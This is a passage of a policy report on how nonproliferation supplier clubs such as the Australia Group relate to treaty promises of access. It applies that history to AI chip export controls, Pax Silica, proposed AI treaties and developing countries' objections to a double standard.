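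Australia's ambassador, Paul O'Sullivan, who was chairing the conference that day, said that the debates on Article XI had raised the issue of export controls, and that the Australia Group had authorised him to read a statement to help dispel some of the concerns. The session record in the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1992) lists the 22 states he spoke for, including the United States, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

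These states undertook to respect Article XI fully. They also undertook to review their measures against the spread of chemicals and related equipment in light of how the convention worked in practice, with the stated aim of lifting those measures for parties that fully complied with it.

The wording gave the members considerable discretion. They promised a review and stated its aim, but did not promise a result or set a date. They did not say who would decide whether a party was in full compliance. The statement did not cover biological items. The members also warned that the wish to offer every country the widest opportunities for development should not enable proliferation.

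A delegate from a buyer country could still reasonably have seen the Group as a stopgap and expected its controls to end. O'Sullivan introduced it as informal consultations that governments had begun when there was no global agreement on export controls. The conference was now about to complete a global agreement on chemical weapons, with inspectors and an article on trade.

### What the members did next

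Three months later a British MP asked whether countries that signed the convention should remain subject to the Group's controls. The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that the Group had promised to review its work "to ensure consistency" with the convention, and that Britain would seek to maintain effective controls, according to Hansard (1992). He did not mention lifting any controls. A promise to review controls for consistency is much weaker than a promise to lift them, because a government can decide that its controls are consistent and keep them all.

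At a meeting in Paris that ended on 1 December 1994, Australia Group members reaffirmed the 1992 statement. They also declared that export licensing fulfilled their duty under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and was consistent with Article XI, because it was "focussed solely on preventing assistance to activities banned under the CWC". The Australia Group (1994) pointed to active chemical and biological weapons programmes in some countries, and did not name any control that its members had lifted or planned to lift.

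The convention entered into force in 1997. The Group's members continued to license sales to its parties, and in June 2002 they adopted new guidelines, as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Australia Group Adopts New CBW Export Control Guidelines* (2002) reported. The version the Group published in 2005 contains one provision that resembles the 1992 offer. It lets a government use quicker licensing for destinations that it judges to have "consistently excellent" non-proliferation credentials. But each supplier chooses those destinations itself, and a treaty party is not entitled to be included, however good its inspection record.

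Critics can therefore call the 1992 statement a broken promise. Suppliers offered an assurance about export controls when they needed other countries to accept a treaty. Those countries joined, and more than thirty years later the controls still apply to them and cover more chemicals. The members can answer that they promised only a review and that some parties have not complied, and on a literal reading they may be right. But the controls still apply even to parties whose compliance nobody disputes, which are the countries the statement had offered relief.

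The members had a good practical reason to keep some control even over sales to fully compliant countries. A dealer in one of them can resell goods to a country that does not comply, so the guidelines ask governments to check whether a buyer plans to re-export. If suppliers had dropped licensing for every compliant party, smugglers could have bought through whichever one had the weakest export controls. The members would have had a stronger case in 1992 if they had explained this risk and offered something narrower, such as faster approvals for compliant parties with their own export controls.

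### Objections, and the case of Syria

During the 1990s and 2000s, many developing countries came to see the Group's activities as incompatible with the aims of the chemical and biological weapons conventions, according to The Trench's *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*. Iran, Cuba and China have been among the most persistent critics. They argue, much as the Non-Aligned Movement does against the nuclear supplier clubs, that a self-selected group has no right to add restrictions to a treaty open to all.

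Iraq's chemical attacks on Iranians led to the creation of the Group, and Iran later joined the CWC. Yet at their June 2026 plenary, the Group's members discussed concerns about chemical and biological weapons activities in several countries, including Iran. An Iranian importer can therefore expect close scrutiny from suppliers that include the western countries whose firms once sold to Iraq.

Besides its legal argument, the Group replies that the burden is small. In the 2005 booklet, it describes the effect on total trade as "minimal" and says members refuse exports only when they have a well-founded concern about diversion. It also says licensing makes firms more confident about selling sensitive goods. This is plausible, since a firm facing heavy penalties for a mistake might otherwise turn away any unfamiliar buyer.

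Outsiders cannot test the claim about trade, because the members share their denials in confidence and the booklet gives no figures for refusals or lost sales. According to the booklet, the measures affect only sales to a small number of countries, so a burden that is trivial for world trade could still be heavy for those countries. The guidelines also let each government restrict exports "for other reasons of public policy consistent with its treaty obligations", so a refusal need not be about weapons.

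Syria provides the best evidence for continuing to control sales to treaty parties. It joined the CWC in 2013, declared a stockpile and let the OPCW oversee its destruction. In 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN found enough information to conclude that Syrian forces had since carried out several chemical attacks. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities began cooperating with inspectors. According to the Australia Group's plenary statement (2026), the OPCW's director-general reported in May 2026 a significant discovery of munitions, chemicals and equipment that the former government had never declared. Syria had therefore hidden part of its programme through more than a decade of treaty membership and inspection, and suppliers would have been badly wrong to rely on its membership alone as evidence that it had disarmed.

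The OPCW had reported for years that it could not confirm Syria's declaration was complete, and in 2021 the convention's parties suspended Syria's voting rights. A rule that lifted export controls only for parties in good standing with the OPCW would therefore have excluded Syria, at least from 2021. Syria's case justifies a strict compliance condition, but it is a weaker argument for keeping export controls on all other parties.

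The convention's trade rules also offer little help when a member is suspected of using chemical weapons, because they are aimed mainly at countries outside the treaty. Chloropicrin is an example. Farmers use it to fumigate soil, and armies used it as a choking agent in the First World War. It is in Schedule 3, so the convention requires an end-use certificate only when the buyer is outside the treaty. Russia is a party, so exports to it don't need one. Ukraine accuses Russian forces of using chloropicrin on the battlefield, and the Group's members have asked the OPCW to investigate. In 2025 they called on all countries to subject exports of chloropicrin to strict controls, as IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* (2025) notes, and they repeated the call in 2026.

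### The votes at the United Nations

In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 76/234, a Chinese proposal on promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. It urged states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations, which is close to the language of Article XI, but it covered sensitive technology in general. The Assembly adopted successors in 2022 (resolution 77/96) and 2024 (resolution 79/80). Support grew each time, reaching 105 votes to 53 in 2024. The resolutions aren't binding, but they gave critics of all four supplier clubs a regular chance to show how many states shared their view.

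None of the Australia Group's 42 member countries voted for any of the three resolutions. Argentina abstained twice and then voted against the 2024 one. India, which joined the Group in 2018, abstained every time. The Group was more united than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, several of whose members supported China.

Kazakhstan's votes are harder to interpret. It was then the only country outside the Group that had formally committed to following the Group's guidelines, yet it voted for all three resolutions. Its government may accept the rules but dislike having a closed group make them. It may also have had reasons unrelated to chemicals for siding with China and Russia, its two largest neighbours.

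As with nuclear trade, the vote totals are poor evidence of how governments viewed the Australia Group in particular. Brockmann attributes much of the support to wider grievances, including unilateral sanctions and individual licensing decisions, which the sponsors grouped together as export controls. A government angry about being refused semiconductors would have voted the same way as one angry about being refused a fermenter.

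Many developing countries have also adopted the Group's rules. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls, and many governments needed a technical list because they were building their control systems from very little. Most of those that have since introduced controls use a version of the Group's lists, either directly or by copying the EU's list, which incorporates them. This gave the lists a much wider reach than the Group's membership. It also quietened the argument about legitimacy for a time, because governments could no longer object to export controls as such, though they could still object to having no part in writing the lists.

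### The Group in 2025 and 2026

The Group has held together better than the other three clubs since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, largely because Russia isn't a member and cannot block its decisions. Brockmann judges that, of the four, it has most consistently agreed changes to its control lists. Members do not formally have to approve every line of the chair's public statement after each annual meeting, so the chair has always managed to issue one and has been able to name particular countries of concern.

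Australia's permanent role also has drawbacks. Australia provides the chair and secretariat and runs the technical subgroups, so other members may leave the work to it. Brockmann finds that the Group has made no major reform in ten years, despite rapid changes in biotechnology. The Group publishes its control lists and the factors members consider before adding an item, but very little guidance on how to apply them. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007. An applicant must make, export or transship the controlled goods, so a country that only buys them cannot join.

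Australia Group members met in Paris from 8 to 12 June 2026, where they updated the control lists again and discussed the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. They welcomed Albania and Montenegro, which in 2025 became the first countries in ten years to commit to following the guidelines without joining the group. The group described export controls as a source of the confidence that makes trade in sensitive goods possible. It also repeated that each member determines proliferation risks for itself, so parties to the CWC still have no common standard they can meet to get easier access.

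Brockmann's main worry is that governments will set controls outside the existing clubs. They increasingly control emerging technologies alone or in smaller groups, for economic advantage as well as security. He gives artificial intelligence as an example of a technology that is relevant to several of the existing clubs. The more forums governments use, the fewer officials and resources they will have for each one, and the less likely they are to apply the same controls to the same goods.

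## Which existing AI arrangements and proposals could supply the club and the treaty?

Governments have begun to coordinate the supply of AI technology outside the four older clubs. The biggest such group is Pax Silica, a US-led coalition. Other governments, including some Pax Silica members, have called for international oversight of frontier AI, and China has proposed an organisation to spread AI's benefits. These efforts are separate, and so far only written proposals combine restrictions on the technology with a promise to share it.

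### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make the supply chains behind AI more secure. In the two-page *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories encourage partnerships on minerals, energy, manufacturing and frontier models, as well as semiconductors and compute.

Two of its sentences matter for a supplier club. In one, the signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" for protecting sensitive technologies. In the other, they undertake to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack of technological advancements" behind the AI economy. The coalition has therefore linked control to access very loosely. Each government enforces its own rules, and the text doesn't define a trusted partner, so a country can't look up how to become one. CEPA's *Pax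 Silica*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, likewise criticises the unclear criteria for participants and the vague commitments.

By November 2026 the declaration had 24 signatories, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. Its list of recent arrivals, together with an earlier one by Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, a hostile commentary, suggests that they are:

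- the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, the Philippines, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE);
- in Europe, the United Kingdom, Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the European Union itself;
- Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama.

Pax Silica has an odd membership for a supplier club. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands make things that chip factories cannot run without, but many other members mainly buy chips, or matter because of their minerals or shipping routes. Some of these buyers would not have had a seat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group, which have little room for countries that only buy. Kazakhstan is a member even though it voted for all three Chinese UN resolutions against export controls. However, the existing members still choose which buyers to admit.

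Taiwan is missing from the list. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), a proposal for an AI agreement, so any club would need Taiwan's cooperation in some form. An informal group could arrange that more easily than a UN treaty, since most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco, ten governments signed a second, more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The State Department called the result "a working partnership with a common baseline and a path to act on it", as quoted in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other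 nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

The baseline consists of two shared definitions. "Critical infrastructure" covers the ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms that the supply chains run on. "Sensitive technologies" covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities. A technology is sensitive if its theft, illicit transfer or acquisition by a hostile actor could:

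- give that actor a significant military or intelligence advantage;
- create undue economic leverage;
- pose risks to national and economic security.

Only the first of these grounds resembles the tests in the older clubs. The San Francisco definition would let a government call a technology sensitive because a rival might gain bargaining power from it, which is true of almost any valuable technology. A supplier that had also signed an AI treaty with an access clause would struggle to justify refusing to supply on that ground.

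The definitions are also too general for a licensing officer to use. An officer reviewing an order for 5,000 chips needs to know whether that chip model requires a licence, and can't determine this from the phrase "significant military or intelligence advantages".

The signatories proposed five working groups to turn the text into practical cooperation. The groups would deal with:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation;
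- the adoption of AI in key economic sectors;
- cooperation along the supply chain;
- "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs;
- security and resilience.

Export licensing would fit most naturally in Pax Silica. One of its aims is to promote export controls among US allies, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which cites Reuters. But its declaration creates no trade bans, tariffs or treaty-like obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), adds that the signatories have not agreed on a common control list.

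The ten also lack an important supplier, the Netherlands, which did not sign on the day. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that advanced chip factories need. The Financial Times expected the Netherlands to sign a week later, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission.

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor infrastructure. In August it invited bids for a cargo-checking system, worth up to $50 million, that would start in Panama. The system would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk and speed up processing for cargo that qualified. A club could use something like it to check whether chips had reached the buyer named on the licence, which is hard to do with paperwork alone. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations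 Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had appropriated, or confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract.

### What Pax Silica would need to become a supplier club

Suppose Japan refuses to license a shipment of specialised equipment because officials suspect that the buyer is a front. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group or the Australia Group, Japan would notify the other members, and the no-undercut rule would then apply to them. Pax Silica has neither denial notices nor such a rule. Unless one of the older clubs covered the equipment, officials in another signatory state could approve the sale a week later without hearing of Japan's refusal.

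Without a common control list, an exporter may need permission in one signatory state and none in the next, so some signatories might not even have a licence application to consider. Adding a list would fix that. Members could then introduce denial notices and a no-undercut rule, which both depend on members controlling roughly the same goods. Members would also have to agree on the grounds for refusing a sale, which would probably be harder than agreeing on the list.

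In the meantime, each government controls its own exports. The United States has the most important controls on AI chips, and it has recently extended controls to models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls Washington's use of these controls "somewhat erratic". The US government also runs the American AI Exports Program, which is assembling packages of mostly American AI technology to offer abroad. Buyers get access on terms that Washington can change.

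Pax Silica could still grow into a club. The Nuclear Suppliers Group published guidelines about three years after its first meetings, and Pax Silica was less than a year old when ten of its members agreed on definitions. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group started with seven governments and one narrow subject. Pax Silica's 24 signatories would have to agree on a list drawn from a field that runs from minerals to data centres, and some signed only after Washington assured them that the text would not bind them.

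### Why the EU was divided

The EU argued for months about whether to join the US-led initiative. *EU splits on US-led initiative* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the EU's main worry was that it might face a new export control regime on AI chips that would strain its internal market. Goods move freely between EU countries, so if Washington gave some of them better terms, chips could flow from those countries to the rest unless the EU put up internal barriers. A Biden administration rule issued in January 2025 had already given only some EU members the best terms for buying AI chips, though the Trump administration withdrew it that May.

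Greece, Finland and Sweden signed Pax Silica on their own, which added to the pressure on the EU to join. The Commission wanted the remaining members to join as a bloc, arguing that coordination with like-minded partners would create openings for European firms. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands agreed and wanted a united front towards Washington, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*. Other members feared that joining would limit the EU's freedom to set its own rules on export controls and foreign investment. France was the loudest sceptic and described the project as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*.

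After consulting the State Department, the Commission came back with assurances that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that cooperation would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy of the European Union", according to Paulic, in *EU member states set to authorise Commission to have EU join*. The Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed for the whole EU. The dispute resumed in the autumn, when Washington circulated the San Francisco text. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the American use of the term "superintelligence" and, again, to the risk to their regulatory autonomy.

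Europeans' record suggests that they would not reject a real AI club. EU countries belong to the older clubs, whose guidelines also aren't legally binding, and the EU copies the Australia Group's lists into its own law. Each member of those clubs can veto a change. The Europeans seem to have objected mainly to having to follow rules that Washington would write. If so, they might accept a club that gave them a veto, even a demanding one, more readily than an undemanding coalition without one.

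### Candidates for the treaty

The closest thing to a mandate for treaty talks is a statement that the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. The European Commission signed it, along with leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Norway's prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories want to require AI companies to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider creating an international body to set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

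On access, the signatories want countries in every region to be able to draw on the scientific expertise and trusted evaluation needed to judge AI, and they don't want AI to deepen the divide over who benefits from it. This expertise and evaluation would help a government decide whether a model is safe to use, but wouldn't provide chips or access to the model. This is a much weaker basis for an access clause than Article IV of the NPT.

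The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, so most of the countries that could supply the technology have made no commitment under it. But Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia, Singapore and the Commission have joined both it and Pax Silica, and Australia and Singapore also signed the San Francisco Declaration. These governments have accepted in principle that frontier AI needs international supervision and that its supply chain needs protecting. They have not yet had to say how either commitment should limit the other.

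Türkiye has called for a UN convention on AI, and Singapore, which also signed the September statement, wants states to explore a UN framework convention on safeguards. Negotiating at the UN would give buyers a say, which they never had in the supplier clubs. It would also bring in many governments that have no chips to withhold, and the treaty would still need the consent of the few that do.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, and followed this up in November. Bessent has said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that involve AI. A wider treaty probably can't work without these two countries, so it helps if they get used to talking to each other. But the dialogue gives other countries no promise they can rely on. It also hasn't stopped the United States from tightening its controls on China. Also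 in November, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres.

China's candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Li warned that a few countries and companies could end up monopolising AI, and said China was willing to share its experience and products with other countries, particularly developing ones. This is the most direct offer of access from a major AI power to the countries outside Pax Silica. But China itself needs American licences to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and can share models and training more easily than the best hardware. Access would also depend on China remaining willing to share, much as access through Pax Silica depends on remaining a trusted partner of the United States.

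### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposed "Chips for Peace", a single agreement that would serve as both the club and the treaty. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech at the UN on sharing nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home against catastrophic risks, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and coordinating to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments.

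The commitments are meant to support each other. Benefit sharing compensates countries for the burden of following safety rules. Both would collapse if a country outside the agreement could freely build dangerous systems, so members would control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. They could extend these controls to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of models known to pose a large risk. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

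The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the package could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether that includes non-democracies such as China. Poorer members could choose from a menu:

- subsidised use of existing frontier models;
- help adapting models to local needs;
- dedicated computing capacity for running models;
- training and other help to build up skills at home;
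- cash.

O'Keefe wants the likely recipients "in the driver's seat" when members define these benefits. He also warns that a country could take chips and weights as its share and then leave the agreement with them. Most of the benefits avoid this problem because members can stop subsidies and switch off remote access. But that also makes them less attractive to a government that worries about being cut off.

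An intergovernmental organisation would publish the safety standards that members negotiated, and members would write them into national law. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also review each other. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

O'Keefe suggests that the export control side of Chips for Peace could at first look like "a 21st-century version of COCOM", the Cold War export control committee. The model fits awkwardly because CoCom, unlike Chips for Peace, had no promise of access to keep. A member that wanted to refuse another member would have to reconcile the refusal with that promise, and the essay offers no procedure for refusing a member short of expulsion. It does propose procedures to check a related problem, "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". The United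 States would have to accept those procedures, and it would have more to lose from them than any other member.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. It would promote research, access and benefit sharing, develop safeguards, and monitor whether countries complied. The agreement would support the agency by allowing a country to import state-of-the-art chips only if the agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI.

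Belfield would build the agreement in stages. States would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and register it. They would then track transfers and audit some chips at random, and later add security features to the hardware. The agreement would formally reinforce the agency's safeguards only in the last stage.

The case for controlling chips rests partly on how few companies make them. Belfield notes that each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A buyer refused by every supplier would therefore have few alternatives. The argument also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make the scheme "much less motivating".

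Certification would improve on the nuclear and chemical clubs in one respect, because an international agency would judge whether a country met the standard, so a supplier could not simply announce that it distrusted the buyer's controls. But the rule, as Belfield states it, bars sales to uncertified countries without obliging anyone to sell to certified ones. Article III.2 of the NPT works the same way, and it left suppliers free to add their own conditions. A certified country that had spent years building a regulator could still be refused, unless the agreement also limited the grounds for refusal.

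Belfield also explores a project in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together. If governments adopted both ideas, a certified country outside the project could buy chips while a smaller group built the most capable models. This would resemble the division between states with and without nuclear weapons, and many of the states without them would dislike it.

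### The draft superintelligence agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty, the most restrictive of the three proposals. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of more dangerous AI until it could proceed safely. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations in total. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Governments have more often set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and only to trigger extra scrutiny.

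Under the draft agreement, members would track AI chips and verify how owners used them, because the leading parties would not trust each other. They would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. Countries outside the agreement could not expect to buy the chips freely, and a separate article covers chip sales.

The access promised here is mostly continued use of today's AI. This is fairer than the NPT in one way, because the strongest countries would accept the same cap as everyone else. But it offers less to countries that have little AI now, because they have less to keep. The institute concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

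### The missing connection

| | Who is in | What outsiders are refused | What insiders receive | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | 24 signatories, ten of them also in the second text at its signing | Nothing jointly; each government applies its own controls | An effort to give "trusted partners" access | Each government |
| September 2026 call on frontier AI | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nothing | Support for access to expertise and evaluation | UN members, if they create a body |
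| US-China dialogue | The United States and China | Nothing jointly | Talks | The two governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as China proposed it in 2025 | Open to other countries, especially developing ones | Nothing | China's offer to share experience and products | China, for what it shares |
| Chips for Peace (proposal) | US allies at the core, most willing states | Chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk weights | Use of models, computing capacity, training, cash | Members set standards; an organisation and peers check them |
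| Secure Chips Agreement (proposal) | States with certified regulation | State-of-the-art chips | Eligibility to import chips; benefit sharing through the agency | An international agency certifies |
| Draft superintelligence agreement (proposal) | A coalition led by the United States and China | Free purchase of AI chips | Continued use of existing AI; protection from others' development | Members, with international verification |

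No existing arrangement provides a complete supplier club or a complete treaty promise of access, let alone both. Pax Silica includes many of the right suppliers but has no common list, denial notices or no-undercut rule. The governments calling for a treaty have not drafted an access clause, and most of the biggest suppliers have not joined their call. The proposals cover more of the design but have no members.

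The suppliers' coalition is therefore ahead of the treaty, as the Australia Group was ahead of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI negotiators have a better opportunity than chemical negotiators had in 1992, because Pax Silica's members have not yet agreed on their controls. Governments that belong to both efforts could ask to negotiate the list and the access clause together. British prime minister Andy Burnham, whose government signed the San Francisco Declaration, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency.

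## Why do excluded states see a double standard, and are they right?

Suppliers apply a double standard when they hold two parties to different rules and no difference in danger explains it. Governments outside the supplier clubs have made this accusation for decades, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for India is one of their best examples. But the accusation covers four separate complaints, and a good reply to one may do nothing for the others:

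- Club members keep technology that they deny to other countries.
- They treat similar buyers differently.
- They give security reasons for controls that benefit their own companies.
- They escape the safety rules that they impose on others.

### What governments asked for at the UN

AI was a major subject when governments met at the UN in New York in September 2026. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised it, up from five delegations four years earlier (Reuters, in Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

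Pakistan came closest to describing the danger of a supplier club. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold back the rest. He wanted humans to restrict the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities, with every state taking part in the decisions under UN auspices. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) adds that Pakistan is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so it has already chosen one source of access.

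Barbados and the Democratic Republic of Congo asked mainly for a say in the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (quoted in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", and objected to them being handed standards they had little part in writing. The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund to build skills and capacity. She also linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. DR Congo mines cobalt and can bargain with it, which many other buyers of AI cannot do.

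Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, made more material requests, calling for technology transfer, training and affordable access to modern technology. In the passage that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and did not ask for help.

Nigeria objected to the emphasis on AI's dangers. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," Vice President Kashim Shettima said in a speech he delivered for President Bola Tinubu (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). He compared AI to a knife, which can kill or save a life in surgery, and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He invited other countries to work with young Nigerians and did not accuse anyone of withholding chips.

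No single concession would satisfy all six. Giving Barbados a say in decisions wouldn't make computing power any cheaper for Bangladesh. Subsidised use of foreign models might give Bangladesh much of what it wants, but India wants to build its own models. Pakistan might accept a treaty limiting frontier AI if the limits applied to everyone, while Nigeria might ask why the treaty was necessary. Some people also object to being included. Tens of thousands protested in the Philippines, which has joined Pax Silica, against the coalition over a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

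All six governments spoke before the San Francisco Declaration and the American chip rule of November, so their statements are evidence of what they feared, not of how they judged either measure. India later signed the declaration.

### China's response to the San Francisco Declaration

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the declaration by repeating that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs in the field. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports this response. It argues that the declaration attaches political conditions to technological cooperation, and that taking part in AI governance should not be "a privilege granted by a handful of countries". It also predicts that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs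 and lose other countries' companies an important market. A shorter piece in the newspaper the next day, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, was harsher and accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain".

This criticism comes from China, which is a target of the controls and has an interest in discrediting them. China's dislike of exclusive groups is also selective, since it belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. The two commentaries are also somewhat inconsistent. The first calls the declaration's principles "feeble" and cites an AP report that American export controls have helped China's chipmakers grow. If that report is right, the declaration is not much of a blockade.

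But the argument about participation doesn't depend on who makes it. Mottley made much the same argument in September, and Barbados, which she leads, has no chip industry to protect.

### Members keep what they deny others

In July 2026, two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made this complaint most forcefully in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They wrote that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity. Communities in the global South supply minerals, land, energy, water and low-paid labour for these systems, but have little power to shape them or benefit from them. A supplier club could make this worse. Today a country that is behind can at least try to catch up by buying compute, but a club could lead governments to protect the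 leaders' commercial advantage by law.

The best reply to the charge of a double standard is that some technologies become more dangerous as more people hold them. If ten developers can each build a model that helps someone make a pathogen, such a model could leak from any of the ten. A country without one is safer if the number stays small, even though it would prefer to be one of the ten. Export controls also did not cause the concentration. The coalitions themselves attribute it to capital, chip manufacturing and huge cloud businesses, so abolishing every control would not give Bangladesh a data centre.

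This reply works only for technology whose spread is itself the danger. It doesn't justify refusing a hospital the chips it needs to run a diagnostic model. It also doesn't explain why the current holders should be the ones to keep the technology, except that they got it first. The nuclear-weapon states faced the same problem, and in the NPT they at least promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

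The excluded states describe the situation accurately, but whether it is a double standard depends on how members treat their own technology. Members can say they apply one standard if they hold that technology under conditions they would accept as safe in another country. Otherwise, they are objecting to the other country itself rather than to the conditions there.

### Similar buyers, different treatment: Singapore

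On 15 November 2026, Singapore and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The next day, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. It said these five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, meaning that chips sold there might end up elsewhere. Singapore was the only signatory among the five.

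Singapore had some reason to feel badly treated. Its police and customs service had begun investigating several companies in February 2025, including Megaspeed, a data centre company headquartered in Singapore that rents out Nvidia chips. That June, Singapore let American officials inspect Megaspeed's goods and documents on site (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Its home affairs ministry has said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigations despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). The Commerce Department also skipped the usual public notice and comment period (CyberScoop, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so companies in the five countries had no formal chance to object first.

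The American case rests largely on Megaspeed, which allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The company denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

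Singapore's trade figures also make chips hard to follow. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its global chip revenue to Singapore, where customers used only 1 per cent of the chips. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of these chips go straight to their final destinations without entering the country, so the gap is not in itself evidence of smuggling. But sales recorded in Singapore are a poor guide to where the chips are.

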